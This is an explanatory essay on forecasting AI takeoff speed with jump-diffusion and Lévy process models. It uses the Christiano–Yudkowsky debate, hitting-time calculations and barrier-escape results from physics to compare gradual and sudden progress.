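# Jump and diffusion models of technological breakthroughs in forecasting AI takeoff

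## What do jumps and diffusion have to do with AI takeoff?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level usefulness to far beyond it. Many people expect a takeoff because AI systems can do some of the work of AI research, which creates a feedback loop. The blogger Scott Alexander describes this loop in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. Early systems such as Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model, speed up AI research a little. Later systems speed it up more, and an AI near human level that worked on its own could do the vast majority of the research and make it go many times faster. Without this loop, past progress in AI would not contribute to future progress, and the field would advance at a constant rate.

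Forecasters who expect an AI takeoff disagree about its shape. Gradualists think many small gains will add up to carry AI across the decisive thresholds, with sudden leaps contributing little. Proponents of the jump view, whom some writers call catastrophists, think a few large leaps will determine when AI crosses them. Both camps mostly expect very rapid change once machines clearly surpass people, but they disagree about how much will already have happened by then.

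Mathematicians have terms for this kind of disagreement. They describe something that moves unpredictably as a mixture of steady movement, many small random steps (diffusion) and sudden jumps. One can then ask which part accounts for most of the change. Diffusion here does not refer to the spread of a technology through the economy or to the image generators called diffusion models.

### A test for a slow takeoff

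Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher and the leading gradualist in this debate, proposed a quantitative test for a slow takeoff, which Alexander quotes in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano expects this, and he also expects a complete eight-year doubling before the first two-year doubling. World output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years would require growth of about 19 percent a year.

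The word "complete" matters here. If output grows 10, 15, 20 and 35 percent in four successive years, it slightly more than doubles. If it then grows 60 percent in the fifth year and 100 percent in the sixth, the takeoff counts as slow, even though the world has gone from ordinary growth to annual doubling in six years. If output instead grows 3 percent every year until a single year in which it doubles, the takeoff counts as fast, because the four-year doubling ends at the same time as the one-year doubling, not before it.

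Alexander reports that Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so "gradualist" describes his position relative to others, not certainty about a slow takeoff. The test also measures economic output rather than AI capabilities. Regulators could keep useful AI products off the market while laboratories steadily improved the underlying systems, and output would then stay flat despite the technical progress.

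### The 2021 discussions

In 2008, before the test existed, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, had this argument on a blog with thousands of readers. Hanson expected something like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades and no single moment of change. Yudkowsky thought the whole process could take between a few hours and a few years, depending on when one starts counting. Christiano argued for the gradual view in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds.

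On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky objected to that essay in an online chat as he read it, then talked with Christiano directly. The transcript, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), shows how easily the two could misunderstand each other. Christiano had headed a passage of the essay "Slower takeoff means faster progress". Yudkowsky called the phrasing disingenuous, because people who hold slow-takeoff views usually expect AI's large impact to come later, counting from 2021. The two claims are compatible, because Christiano was counting back from the arrival of a very powerful system. He expected weaker systems to have already transformed the world by then, so more would have happened by any given date before that arrival.

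Several other researchers joined further sessions that September and October. They argued about the Wright brothers, nuclear weapons, start-up companies and Steve Jobs, but their views did not converge. Nate Soares, one of the participants, observed that whenever one side tried to apply the other's way of thinking to a new case, the resulting predictions seemed bad.

A reader then commented on the conversation about technology forecasting and gradualism on LessWrong, the forum that carried the transcripts. The commenter proposed that everyone in the debate had in mind a random process for how the world changes, and that they disagreed about which parts of it could be deleted without much changing the date at which AI crosses the threshold. Gradualists would delete the jumps, and catastrophists would delete the diffusion. The commenter suspected that Yudkowsky would keep both. If so, the participants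 could trade examples for weeks without addressing their disagreement, because how each person saw an example depended on which part of the process they thought could be deleted.

### The basic terms in a savings account

A couple have £4,000 and need £20,000 for a deposit on a flat. Mathematicians call the set of all balances their account could show the state space. The couple want to know when the balance will first reach £20,000, which is called the hitting time.

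They set aside £300 a month, which is the drift, or the predictable part of the movement. At that rate alone, they would have the deposit in about four and a half years. Drift need not be constant. If the account pays interest, the balance grows a little faster as it gets larger. The diffusion is the small random changes, such as pay from an extra shift or a parking fine, that move the balance a little above or below the trend. Each change is too small to notice on its own, but over a few years they can shift the date they reach the deposit by months.

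After ten months, an aunt dies and leaves the couple £12,000. This is a jump because their balance goes from £7,000 to £19,000 at once, without passing through the amounts in between. It brings the hitting time forward by more than three years.

Now suppose the couple receive a state benefit that shrinks as their savings rise from £8,000 to £12,000. Inside that range every pound they save costs them income, so the balance tends to slide back towards £8,000. Above £12,000 they have no benefit left to lose, so saving is easy again. The range is a barrier that the couple must cross against this downward pull. The legacy would carry them over it at once. A run of good months might also get them across, but one bad month in the middle could undo their progress.

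A ratchet changes those odds by preventing gains from being lost. If the couple move each surplus into a fixed-term account that they cannot draw on, a bad month no longer reduces what they saved in good ones. Each new surplus adds to the earlier ones, so their good luck can be spread over separate months.

If the couple's savings changed mainly through drift and diffusion, a stranger could estimate their hitting time fairly well from three years of bank statements, and other savers' statements would help too. But none of these statements contain information about a legacy from the aunt, and legacies are rare and vary enormously between families. Much of the disagreement over whether the history of other technologies is informative about AI is about whether AI will reach its thresholds through gradual progress, like the couple's saving, or through a sudden jump, like an inheritance.

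### Fast, continuous, predictable

The terms "slow" and "fast" takeoff mix up how long the process lasts, whether it is continuous, and whether anyone can see it coming. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, a LessWrong post, describes its writer's long-held assumption that a slow takeoff was one that took more calendar time. Christiano happened to expect both a longer wait and a smoother path, which helped people conflate the two. The post tentatively predicts that a smooth takeoff would finish sooner than a sharp one, because AI would contribute to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody would seriously use it for that purpose until near the end.

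Alexander illustrates how progress can be continuous and still very fast. Suppose that an AI's effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year, and that people can measure it only vaguely. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal about improvement on a benchmark, and in the year it goes from 66 to 200, society changes completely. The growth rate stays the same throughout the climb from 0.1 to 200, which takes about seven years, but the last year adds 134 points, twice as much as all the earlier years together. In a jump-diffusion model, this process would be accelerating drift with no jumps.

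The length of a takeoff is also separate from the length of the wait before it. One commenter under the LessWrong post imagined that the first AI able to transform the economy takes 3 × 10<sup>33</sup> computing operations to train, and that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, takes 10<sup>34</sup>. Both might be decades away, because nobody can yet afford either. But superintelligence would take only about three times as much computation, so once the money and chips are available, developers might get from one to the other in a year just by scaling up training, which would make the takeoff smooth and short.

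Whether a change is continuous doesn't determine whether it is predictable. A pension that pays out a lump sum on a set birthday makes the balance jump, but the jump can be forecast to the day. A freelancer's savings may change only gradually and still be hard to forecast, because the rate at which work comes in keeps changing. The same commenter argued that AI progress can consist entirely of small innovations and still follow no reliable trend if the pace of innovation or investment varies a lot.

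Whether progress looks continuous also depends on what it is plotted against. *Continuity Assumptions* separates continuity in calendar time from continuity in learning effort, and gives the Go-playing programs AlphaGo and AlphaZero as a case where the apparent jump shrinks a good deal when progress is plotted against effort instead of time. This supports gradualism less than it may seem to, because governments have to respond in calendar time, where the jump is still sudden.

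Commenters on the "slow takeoff" post also noted that the term can mean more than ten years to one person and more than six months to another. A sensible fix, which one of them already uses, is to name a starting point and an end point and estimate how long it might take to get from one to the other.

### What depends on the answer

The speed of takeoff most obviously affects how much warning people get. In a slow takeoff, as Alexander describes it, people can see that something enormous is happening before the situation becomes desperate, so governments and companies have time to organise. Ordinary political and economic competition then settles the outcome, and no single actor controls it. In a fast takeoff, transformative AI may arrive while conventional wisdom still puts it thirty years away. Whoever builds it first could control the process alone, but would have to rely on preparations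 people had made without seeing what was coming. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has reason to work on institutions and policy, while someone who expects a fast one has reason to get the technical details right in advance.

The answer also affects how far to trust trend lines. If progress comes in small steps, past data on computing power, investment and test scores deserve a lot of weight. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) accept that such data have real predictive value in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND that language models drafted under human direction. But they count the speed of capability gain among the main sources of disagreement between forecasters, and they want monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extrapolate. They suggest tying reassessment to observable events,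 such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks unaided, or AI automating more than half of AI research. This advice is useful if those events happen far enough before the threshold to give warning. On the jump view, that margin may be very small, and monitoring can detect a jump only after it has happened.

Jumps also make it harder to know whether safety methods will carry over to new systems. Developers can test a method only on systems that exist. If each system differs little from the last, they can try the method on a weaker system, see where it starts to fail, fix it and try again on the next. A jump removes the intermediate systems, so a method that worked on every system before the jump will have had no relevant test when developers first use it on a system after the jump.

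Continuity makes this problem easier but doesn't solve it, and *Continuity Assumptions* states that continuity does not imply safety. The difficulty depends on how much AI systems change in the time a test takes. In Alexander's example, a team that needs a year to check its method on the system at 66 will finish just as the system at 200 appears.

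## How can one model contain both steady progress and sudden breakthroughs?

The LessWrong commenter who proposed deleting parts of the random process had in mind a type of model that physicists and finance theorists already use. It starts from a state, which is a list of numbers that describe the world, such as computing power, investment and the abilities of the best AI systems. The list can be as detailed as the forecaster likes, but a single number, the level of AI capability, is enough to show how the model works.

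The state changes according to a stochastic differential equation, which is a rule for the next small change given the current state and some randomness. Gao, Duan and colleagues (2018), in *Mean exit time and escape probability for dynamical systems*, study a simple version:

dX<sub>t</sub> = f(X<sub>t</sub>) dt + dL<sub>t</sub>

X<sub>t</sub> is the state at time t, and dX<sub>t</sub> is its change over a very short time dt. The function f is a predictable push whose strength can depend on the current state. Any stretch where f points backwards is a barrier. The last term, dL<sub>t</sub>, is the change in a random process L over the same time.

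The commenter assumed that L is a Lévy process. Its movement in one period carries no information about its movement in any other period (independent increments). The odds of a given movement depend only on the length of the period (stationary increments), so they are the same for a year in the 1990s as for a year in the 2020s.

### Drift, diffusion and jumps in one formula

Every Lévy process is a sum of drift, diffusion and jumps, and there is no fourth ingredient. This follows from the Lévy–Khintchine formula, which for a single number, and apart from a change of letters, Gao and colleagues write as:

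E[exp(iuL<sub>t</sub>)] = exp( t × [ iuθ − ½σ²u² + ∫ (exp(iuy) − 1 − iuy·I(y)) ν(dy) ] )

On the left, E means the average over all the values that L<sub>t</sub> could take, i is the square root of −1, and u is any real number. If this average is the same for two processes at every value of u, then every outcome at time t has the same odds in both.

On the right, θ is the drift per year, and σ² is the diffusion's variance per year, which measures how widely the small random steps spread the outcome. For any range of jump sizes that excludes zero, ν gives the average number of such jumps per year. The integral sign ∫ adds up the contributions of all jump sizes y. I(y) equals 1 for jumps smaller than one unit in either direction and 0 for the rest. It is included to handle small jumps, which can be infinitely frequent, and it causes a complication discussed later.

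The model's characteristic function, which uniquely identifies its probability distribution, is an exponential whose exponent is the sum of a drift term, a diffusion term and a jump term. The function is therefore the product of three factors, one for each term. Characteristic functions multiply in this way when independent processes are added, so a forecaster can simulate the drift, the diffusion and the jumps separately and add the results.

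Describing the diffusion takes one number, σ², or a table of covariances if the state has several components that move together. Describing the jumps takes a list of rates, and the rates that matter most may be for jumps that hardly ever happen. The commenter traced the dispute over the history of other technologies to this difference, because diffusions are all rather alike while jump processes can differ in every rate.

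Apart from I(y), the mathematics supports the part about jumps better than the part about diffusion. Two diffusions have the same general form, but the formula doesn't imply that printing and AI have the same variance, let alone the same drift. Gradualists still need a separate argument that the two histories are comparable.

### The threshold and the deletion test

The model so far doesn't represent the arrival of AI, so the commenter adds a yes/no question about the state, such as "is there transformative AI yet?" Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The hitting time is the first time the answer is yes. It is random because the path is random, and the model determines its distribution.

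Asking whether AI has arrived puts a discontinuity into every model, as the commenter pointed out, because the answer changes from no to yes instantly even if the underlying state crosses the threshold gradually. Both camps can therefore talk about an arrival date for AI without believing in jumps.

We can call a random term negligible for a given threshold if setting it to zero, while leaving everything else alone, hardly changes the hitting times.

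A gradualist only has to think that the model doesn't need jumps, so the commenter's description of the gradualist's world as basically a diffusion isn't quite right. Someone who expects growth to accelerate smoothly is relying mostly on drift, and might drop the diffusion as well.

### Two models with the same average

Suppose AI capability is 5 units short of the threshold. In Model A, the diffusion model, it drifts upward by 1 unit a year with a variance of 5 a year, so each year's change is typically within about 2.2 units of the trend. In Model B, the jump model, capability stays constant except for jumps of 5 units, which occur at random times at an average rate of 0.2 a year.

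For a diffusion with upward drift, the hitting time follows an inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is the distance divided by the drift, or 5/1 = 5 years. Its variance is the distance times the yearly variance, divided by the cube of the drift, or 5 × 5/1³ = 25. In the jump model, one jump is enough, so the hitting time is the wait for the first jump, which has a mean of 1/0.2 = 5 years and a variance of 1/0.2² = 25.

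Two forecasters can report the same average date and spread but give different chances of a crossing within a given time.

| Time from now | Diffusion model | Jump model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.002% | 5% |
| 1 year | 6% | 18% |
| 2 years | 27% | 33% |
| 5 years | 67% | 63% |
| 10 years | 89% | 86% |

The models disagree most over short periods, because a diffusion takes time to cover five units, while a jump is equally likely on any day. For someone deciding what to have ready by the end of the quarter, the chance of a five-unit advance by then is one in 50,000 under the diffusion model and one in 20 under the jump model.

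Under the deletion test, the jump model never crosses the threshold without its jumps. Without its diffusion, the diffusion model crosses after exactly five years. The mean crossing time is unchanged, but there is no longer a 6 percent chance of crossing in the first year, or any chance of crossing late. Whether the diffusion was negligible depends on whether one cares about the average date or about early arrival, and the comment leaves that open.

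Suppose four years pass without a crossing. This happens 43 percent of the time in the diffusion model and 45 percent in the jump model, so the wait alone is almost no evidence for either model.

In the jump model, after four years of a flat line, the chance of a crossing in the fifth year is still 18 percent and the expected wait is still five years. In the diffusion model, capability has moved during those four years, and the chance of a crossing depends heavily on its current level. The chance in the fifth year is 78 percent if capability is at 4, 31 percent if it is at 2, and 6 percent again if it has slipped back to 0.

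Despite four years of upward drift, the paths that have not yet crossed the threshold are at only about 0.2 on average, because most of the paths with favorable random shocks have already crossed. An observer who knows only that the threshold has not been crossed should put the chance of crossing it in the fifth year at about 22 percent under the diffusion model, close to the jump model's 18 percent. Telling the models apart therefore requires measuring progress along the way.

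Even then, four flat years provide little information about the jumps. A rate of 0.2 a year fits them reasonably well, but a rate of 0.5 would also produce four years without a jump 14 percent of the time, and a rate of zero would always do so. The flat years are no evidence of how large a jump would be. *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (2009) makes the more general point that one can hope to infer something about jumps that occurred on the observed path, but nothing about jumps the model allows that did not occur.

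The drift of a diffusion model is also hard to estimate. Frequent measurement quickly gives a precise estimate of the variance, but estimating the drift takes years, however often we measure. After four years, the average yearly gain in the diffusion model estimates the drift with a standard error of about 1.1 units, slightly more than the drift itself.

### When small jumps count as diffusion

The jump model gains an average of 0.2 × 5 = 1 unit a year, with a variance of 0.2 × 5² = 5. The diffusion model has the same mean and variance. The two behave differently because a single jump covers the whole distance to the threshold.

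If the threshold is 500 units away, the difference between the two models almost disappears. The diffusion model takes 500 years on average to reach it, with a standard deviation of 50 years. The jump model needs a hundred jumps, which take the same average time with the same standard deviation. In both models, the chance of crossing before year 400 is between 1 and 2 percent. Individual jumps matter less here because each covers only 1 percent of the distance, whereas a single 5-unit jump is enough to cross a threshold 5 units away.

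*Implementable coupling of Lévy process and Brownian motion* (Fomichov, González Cázares and Ivanovs, 2021) gives a bound for this effect. Brownian motion is the standard mathematical model of pure diffusion. The paper bounds the gap between it and a Lévy process of the same variance by a quantity that grows with the fourth power of the jump sizes. Following the process for n times as long, and shrinking the vertical scale to match, reduces that quantity by a factor of n. The bound requires a finite fourth moment, so very large jumps must be rare enough to keep the average fourth power of the jump sizes finite.

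Shrinking the jumps gives the same result as moving the threshold. A process with a drift of 1 unit a year and an average of 250 upward and 250 downward jumps of 0.1 units each year has a variance of 500 × 0.1² = 5 per year. It has no diffusion component, since σ² is zero in its Lévy–Khintchine formula, but for a threshold 5 units away nobody would need to distinguish it from the diffusion model.

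People who simulate such processes use this by choosing a cutoff, keeping the jumps above it, and replacing the smaller ones with extra diffusion of the same variance. *Normal Convergence Using Malliavin Calculus With Applications and Examples* (2017) gives a formula for this that adds the variance of the small jumps to σ². The replacement isn't always accurate. *Error bounds for small jumps of Lévy processes* (2010) cites a theorem by Asmussen and Rosiński on exactly when it works as the cutoff shrinks. Roughly, each small jump must be tiny compared with the typical movement that the small jumps produce together.

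Taken literally, the record of the best AI system on the market consists entirely of jumps, because it changes only on release days. Whether to treat those releases as jumps or as diffusion depends on how far away the threshold is.

The result of the deletion test can also depend on the cutoff between small and big jumps. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod (2010), in *Is Brownian motion necessary to model high-frequency data?*, note that this cutoff is arbitrary and that moving it amounts to adjusting the drift. The adjustment is harmless as long as one keeps every term, but the test deletes the jumps. Suppose capability rises only by random jumps of half a unit, twice a year on average. With the cutoff at 1 unit, as in the formula above, the bookkeeping term I(y) moves the average gain from these jumps, 1 unit a year, into the drift. If the jumps are then deleted, capability still reaches a threshold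 5 units away in five years. With the cutoff at 0.1 units, the drift is zero, so capability never rises once the jumps are deleted. Two people testing an identical process could therefore reach opposite conclusions unless they agree beforehand on how large a step must be to count as a jump and on where its average gain belongs.

How often the data are sampled also affects whether an observer can identify a jump. In the diffusion model, a rise of 5 units in one day would be more than 40 standard deviations from normal, so an observer with daily data could safely call it a jump. The same rise in yearly data would not be enough to identify a jump, because diffusion and drift alone produce a yearly rise of 5 or more about once in 27 years.

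Aït-Sahalia and Jacod built statistical tests that use such differences by comparing a stock's price changes at different sampling intervals. They found evidence of a continuous component alongside the jumps. They also warn that when very small jumps are frequent enough, paths with and without diffusion can look much the same. Stock prices suit these tests because they provide an enormous number of observations, and no record of AI progress has nearly as many.

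Heavy tails stop large jumps from blending into diffusion. The standard examples are the α-stable processes that Gao and colleagues study, in which the rate of jumps of size y falls off as 1/|y|<sup>1+α</sup>. Here α lies between 0 and 2, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. When α is 1, jumps of more than 100 units are a tenth as common as jumps of more than 10 units, which is far more common than under a normal distribution. The variance is infinite. Viewed over a longer period and rescaled, the process is statistically unchanged, so large jumps remain just as prominent.

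This changes how waiting times grow with distance. Gao and colleagues give a formula for the mean time such a process takes to leave an interval when it has no drift. By that formula, making the interval ten times wider multiplies the mean wait by 100 for pure diffusion, by 10 when α is 1 and by about 3 when α is 0.5. Someone who extrapolated from small movements as if the process were a diffusion would badly overestimate the wait for a distant threshold.

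Real technologies presumably have a largest possible jump, where the tail of the jump-size distribution ends. But this limit makes little difference to the forecast if it is larger than the distance to the threshold.

### Acceleration and feedback

A plain Lévy process has stationary increments, so its expected progress is the same every year, but almost everyone in the takeoff debate expects progress to accelerate. A logarithmic scale solves part of this problem, because growth at a constant percentage rate becomes a constant drift. For example, Alexander's imaginary AI that triples its IQ every year has a constant drift on this scale.

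If the growth rate itself rises, the coefficients have to depend on the state. In the equation above, f(X<sub>t</sub>) makes the drift depend on the state, and a modeller can make the random terms depend on it too. *Solutions of Lévy-driven SDEs with unbounded coefficients as Feller processes* (2016) treats processes whose drift, diffusion and jump measure vary with position. *The Symbol Associated with the Solution of a Stochastic Differential Equation* (2009) describes Lévy processes as the special case with constant coefficients.

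The feedback loop from AI research enters here. Another LessWrong reader, frustrated that the two sides were treating continuous and discrete models as rivals, suggested a minimal equation for it:

da/dt = h + ra

Here a is the quality of AI, h is the speed at which humans improve it, and r measures how much AI's own work adds. Progress is nearly linear while a is small, because most of it comes from human effort. Growth becomes exponential once a is well above h/r and AI contributes most of the improvement.

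If h = 1 and a starts at zero, then without feedback a reaches 5 after five years and 50 after fifty. With feedback of r = 0.2, it reaches 5 after about three and a half years and 50 after twelve. Feedback changes only the drift, so the equation still contains no jumps or randomness, even though its graph looks like a dramatic takeoff. A forecaster can therefore accept that AI will speed up AI research enormously and still be a gradualist.

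However, feedback changes how much time a jump saves. In this example, a jump of 5 units at the start makes progress reach 50 three and a half years sooner, because early gains speed up later progress. A jump from 45 to 50 saves about six months. Without feedback, either jump would save five years.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, applied a feedback model to the whole world economy since 10,000 BCE. Leaving out the random shocks and a smaller term, his equation is:

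dy/dt = s × y<sup>1+B</sup>

Here y is world output, s is a constant and B is the strength of the feedback. Growth is exponential if B is zero, but if B is above zero, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and output reaches infinity at a finite date. Roodman's preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

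The shocks in his model allow for alternative histories in which, for instance, an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years, but they hardly affect whether an explosion eventually happens. Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion and a probability of about 10<sup>−69</sup> that it never happens.

This model has drift and diffusion but no jumps, and it fits well, with most historical observations falling between the 40th and 60th percentiles of its predictions. Even the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions look like mild fluctuations around the trend. This gives gradualism some support, but less than it seems, because the early estimates of output are centuries or millennia apart, too far apart to distinguish a jump from a fast continuous rise.

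Roodman doesn't take the infinity literally. It conflicts with physics and is hard to reconcile with American output per person, which has grown at a fairly steady 1.7 percent a year since 1820. An earlier forecast is also a reason for caution. In 1960, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted the same kind of equation to world population and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has since slowed to about 1 percent a year. A model whose drift depends on the state extrapolates well only while the feedback keeps working as it did in the data.

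### How general is the model?

The commenter claimed that the model covers basically any random process in continuous time where the past affects the future only through the present state (the Markov property) and the rules do not depend on the calendar date.

This is nearly right, provided the coefficients may depend on the state. Feller processes are a large class of well-behaved Markov processes. A theorem by von Waldenfels and Courrège shows that, under a technical condition on smooth functions, a Feller process has a drift, a diffusion and a jump measure at each position. *An Introduction to Lévy and Feller Processes* (2016) cites work by Schnurr on which processes can be described this way. They are essentially the Itô processes with jumps, a very wide class that doesn't include all Markov processes. For example, a particle that diffuses freely except at one point, which it tends to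 leave upward more often than downward, needs an additional term. I doubt that any AI forecast depends on such exceptions.

The two conditions matter more in practice. Two years with the same level of AI capability can have quite different prospects if investment is rising in one and collapsing in the other, so capability alone does not have the Markov property. The modeller can fix this by including investment in the state, and can also include the date if a law takes effect on a fixed date. With enough such additions the model can fit almost any history, but each one adds more coefficients to estimate. The model is general enough for both camps to use it to express their forecasts, but this generality doesn't support any particular forecast.

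### Keeping both random terms

The commenter's third option, which Yudkowsky may hold, is that neither the diffusion nor the jumps are negligible. This would reconcile several things Yudkowsky had said. He could extrapolate trends in fields where small steps dominate, hold that trends sometimes break upward, and give very little weight to trend-based predictions about human-level AI. This is the commenter's reconstruction, and Yudkowsky did not put his view in these terms.

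Adding a jump to the diffusion model lets it include both steady progress and sudden breakthroughs. In this example, the model keeps its threshold 5 units away, its drift of 1 and its variance of 5, but also has a jump that comes once every 20 years on average and is large enough to cross the threshold from any level of progress.

| Version | Mean hitting time | Chance of crossing within a year |
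|---|---|---|
| Drift, diffusion and jumps | 4.0 years | 11% |
| Jumps deleted | 5.0 years | 6% |
| Diffusion deleted | 4.4 years | 5% |

Deleting either random term roughly halves the chance of an early crossing, so neither passes the test. Which matters more depends on the period. Over the long run, jumps cause only about a fifth of the crossings, and the rest happen gradually, as a gradualist would expect. Within the first three months, jumps cause nearly all of them. The chance of a crossing by jump in that period is 1.2 percent, compared with 0.002 percent by drift and diffusion.

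Past data may not show that the process can jump. A twenty-year record has a 37 percent chance of containing no jumps, and a forecaster who fitted a pure diffusion model to such a record would find nothing wrong with the fit.

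## What carries a system over a barrier, many small steps or one leap?

Neither of the two models compared above included anything that pushes capability back. When there is a barrier, gains made partway across tend to be lost, as the couple's savings were between £8,000 and £12,000. The LessWrong commenter thought the two camps have different intuitions about crossing barriers. To gradualists, their opponents seem not to understand how physical systems cross energy barriers. They expect a system to "tunnel" through a large barrier in one jump, when it would more probably cross gradually, by diffusion and ratcheting.

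In quantum mechanics, "tunnelling" means that a particle gets past a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The commenter used the word as a metaphor for a random jump long enough to land on the far side. Physicists have compared such jumps with gradual climbing, and their results mostly go against the gradualist's view when the barrier is high and there is no ratchet.

### Wells, barriers and noise

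Suppose a marble sits in a tray with two hollows and a ridge between them. The height of the surface at each position x is the potential, V(x), and the curve is a potential-energy landscape. The hollows are wells and the ridge is a barrier. Left alone, the marble rolls to the bottom of the nearest well and stays there. If someone shakes the tray, the marble jitters near the bottom and occasionally ends up in the other well.

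In the earlier equation for dX<sub>t</sub>, the push f is now the downhill slope, −V′(x), and the shaking is the random term. These models also assume so much friction that the marble cannot build up speed, so only the shaking can get it over the barrier.

A barrier has a height ΔV, measured from the bottom of the well to the top of the ridge, and a width w, the horizontal distance between those two points. In technology, the barrier might be a stretch where partial progress brings no benefit yet, and the noise might be the varying luck of many projects. Whether the height or the width determines how long the system takes to cross depends on the kind of noise.

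### Climbing in small steps

Under Gaussian noise, which is pure diffusion, the marble has to pass through every point on the slope. Kramers' law gives the mean time it takes to get from one well to the other when the noise is weak:

T ≈ [ 2π / √( V″(a) × |V″(b)| ) ] × exp( 2ΔV / σ² )

Here a is the bottom of the well, b is the top of the barrier, V″ measures how sharply the surface curves at each, and σ² is the variance of the noise per unit of time. The prefactor, in square brackets, sets the basic timescale, but the exponential usually matters far more. Each extra unit of barrier height, measured in noise units as 2ΔV/σ², multiplies the wait by e, or about 2.7. A barrier of 5 units multiplies the basic timescale by 148, one of 10 units by 22,000 and one of 20 units by 485 million.

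The exponential arises because the marble keeps rolling back down the slope after small climbs. While it is in the well, the fraction of time it spends at a given height falls exponentially with that height. Each equal increase in the barrier's height therefore makes visits to the top rarer by the same factor.

Yuan (2025), in *Lévy noise drives an exponential acceleration in transition rates within metastable systems*, simulated a landscape with a barrier 0.25 high and a well one unit away on each side. With a noise variance of 0.1, the barrier is 5 noise units high. Kramers' law then gives a mean escape time of 659 time units, compared with 642.5 in the simulation.

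Most systems outside physics have no literal landscape. *Kramers' law* (2011), a review of proofs of the formula, describes one approach that establishes the exponential for a wider class of systems but can't determine the prefactor. For such systems, the exponential is therefore more reliable than any date calculated from the law.

### Leaping across

Now suppose the shaking includes occasional violent jolts whose sizes have a heavy tail, as in the α-stable processes described earlier. A large enough jolt throws the marble over the ridge before the slope can pull it back.

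Capała, Dybiec and Gudowska-Nowak (2019), in *Peculiarities of escape kinetics in the presence of athermal noises*, show why height drops out. During a short time Δt, a slope of average steepness ΔV/w pulls the marble back by (ΔV/w) × Δt. A jump that clears the barrier in that time must therefore cover w + (ΔV/w) × Δt. As Δt shrinks to zero, the second term vanishes and only the width is left. The rate of jumps longer than w falls as 1/w<sup>α</sup>, so for weak noise the mean escape time is:

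T ≈ K × (w/σ)<sup>α</sup>

K depends only on α, and σ is the noise strength. If a jump lasted long enough for the slope to act on the marble along the way, the barrier's height would matter again.

Simulations support the formula, although the early ones didn't settle whether barrier height matters. Chechkin, Gonchar and colleagues (2005), in *Barrier crossing of a Lévy flight*, used a landscape like Yuan's. With α at 1 and a noise strength of 0.00316, crossings took 1,058 time units on average, within about 6 percent of their theoretical estimate. Their exponential formula for Gaussian noise gives roughly 10<sup>34</sup> at the same noise strength, though noise strength isn't quite the same quantity in the two cases. But they warned against concluding that height makes no difference, because in their landscape a change in width also changes the height.

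del Amo and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Escape by jumps and diffusion by α-stable noise across the barrier*, closed this gap with a double well whose height and width they could vary separately. When the noise was weak, the escape time depended on width alone. Their formulas show how differently the two kinds of noise respond to changes. For a barrier that starts at 6 noise units, and for jumps with α equal to 1, the mean escape time grows by these factors:

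| Change | Diffusion only | Heavy-tailed jumps |
|---|---|---|
| Barrier twice as high | about 200 | no change |
| Barrier twice as wide | 4 | 2 |
| Noise half as strong | about 66 million | 2 |

Chechkin and colleagues found that escape times under heavy-tailed noise follow an exponential distribution, as they do under Gaussian noise. As in the earlier jump model, a long wait therefore does not make a crossing more likely, whether the system climbs the barrier in small steps or leaps over it.

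This weakens the link between small steps and advance warning. In the diffusion model without a barrier, an observer who saw capability at 4 out of 5 could expect a crossing soon. With a high barrier, the marble spends nearly all its time near the bottom of the well, and the climb that succeeds is brief compared with the wait. The marble still passes through the intermediate points, but an observer may have little time to notice.

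### When both routes are open

Real noise may contain both small steps and jumps. Yuan argues that when escapes by either route are rare and independent, their rates add:

total escape rate = rate of successful climbs + rate of sufficient jumps

A single jump is sufficient if it is long enough to clear the barrier from the bottom of the well. Unless small steps and single jumps carry the system over the barrier at similar rates, the faster route largely determines how long the crossing takes to occur.

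In Yuan's simulations, adding jumps to the Gaussian noise, one every ten time units on average, cut the mean escape time from 642.5 to 28.5. But the jumps also doubled the total variance, and by Kramers' law, doubling the variance of the Gaussian noise would have cut the time to about 54 without any jumps. The comparison is fairer with the total variance held at 0.1, where the mean escape time was 642.5 with Gaussian noise alone and 26.8 with jumps alone.

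Even this comparison needs a correction, because Yuan derived the general theory for jumps that are equally likely in both directions, while all the jumps in these simulations went towards the barrier, with a steady backward drift to cancel their average. If half of the jumps had gone the other way, the wait would have roughly doubled, but leaping would still have been about twelve times as fast as climbing.

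Jumps help this much only if they are long enough. When Yuan halved the typical jump size, with a Gaussian variance of 0.05, the mean escape time rose from 32.5 to 480.3. The change cut the share of jumps longer than one unit from 37 percent to 2 percent.

Which route is faster also depends on the strength of the noise. Del Amo and Ditlevsen found that when α is slightly below 2, the escape time follows Kramers' law until the noise is weak enough, then follows the law for jumps. As the noise weakens, the time needed to climb the barrier in small steps grows exponentially, while the wait for a large enough jump grows only as a power law. Crossings therefore become rarer, and each one is more likely to be caused by a leap.

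Whether a system crosses a barrier by jumping or by small steps also depends on the barrier's shape. In one of their examples, a particle moved between two wells with the same noise in both. The left well was deep and narrow, with a barrier 5 high and 1.5 wide, and the right well was shallow and wide, with a barrier 0.5 high and 3.2 wide. The particle left the left well in single jumps but could climb out of the right one in many steps. By the deletion test, jumps can therefore be essential for crossing one threshold and nearly negligible for another, even when the process is the same. Evidence that small steps carried a technology across low barriers doesn't show that they will carry it across a high one.

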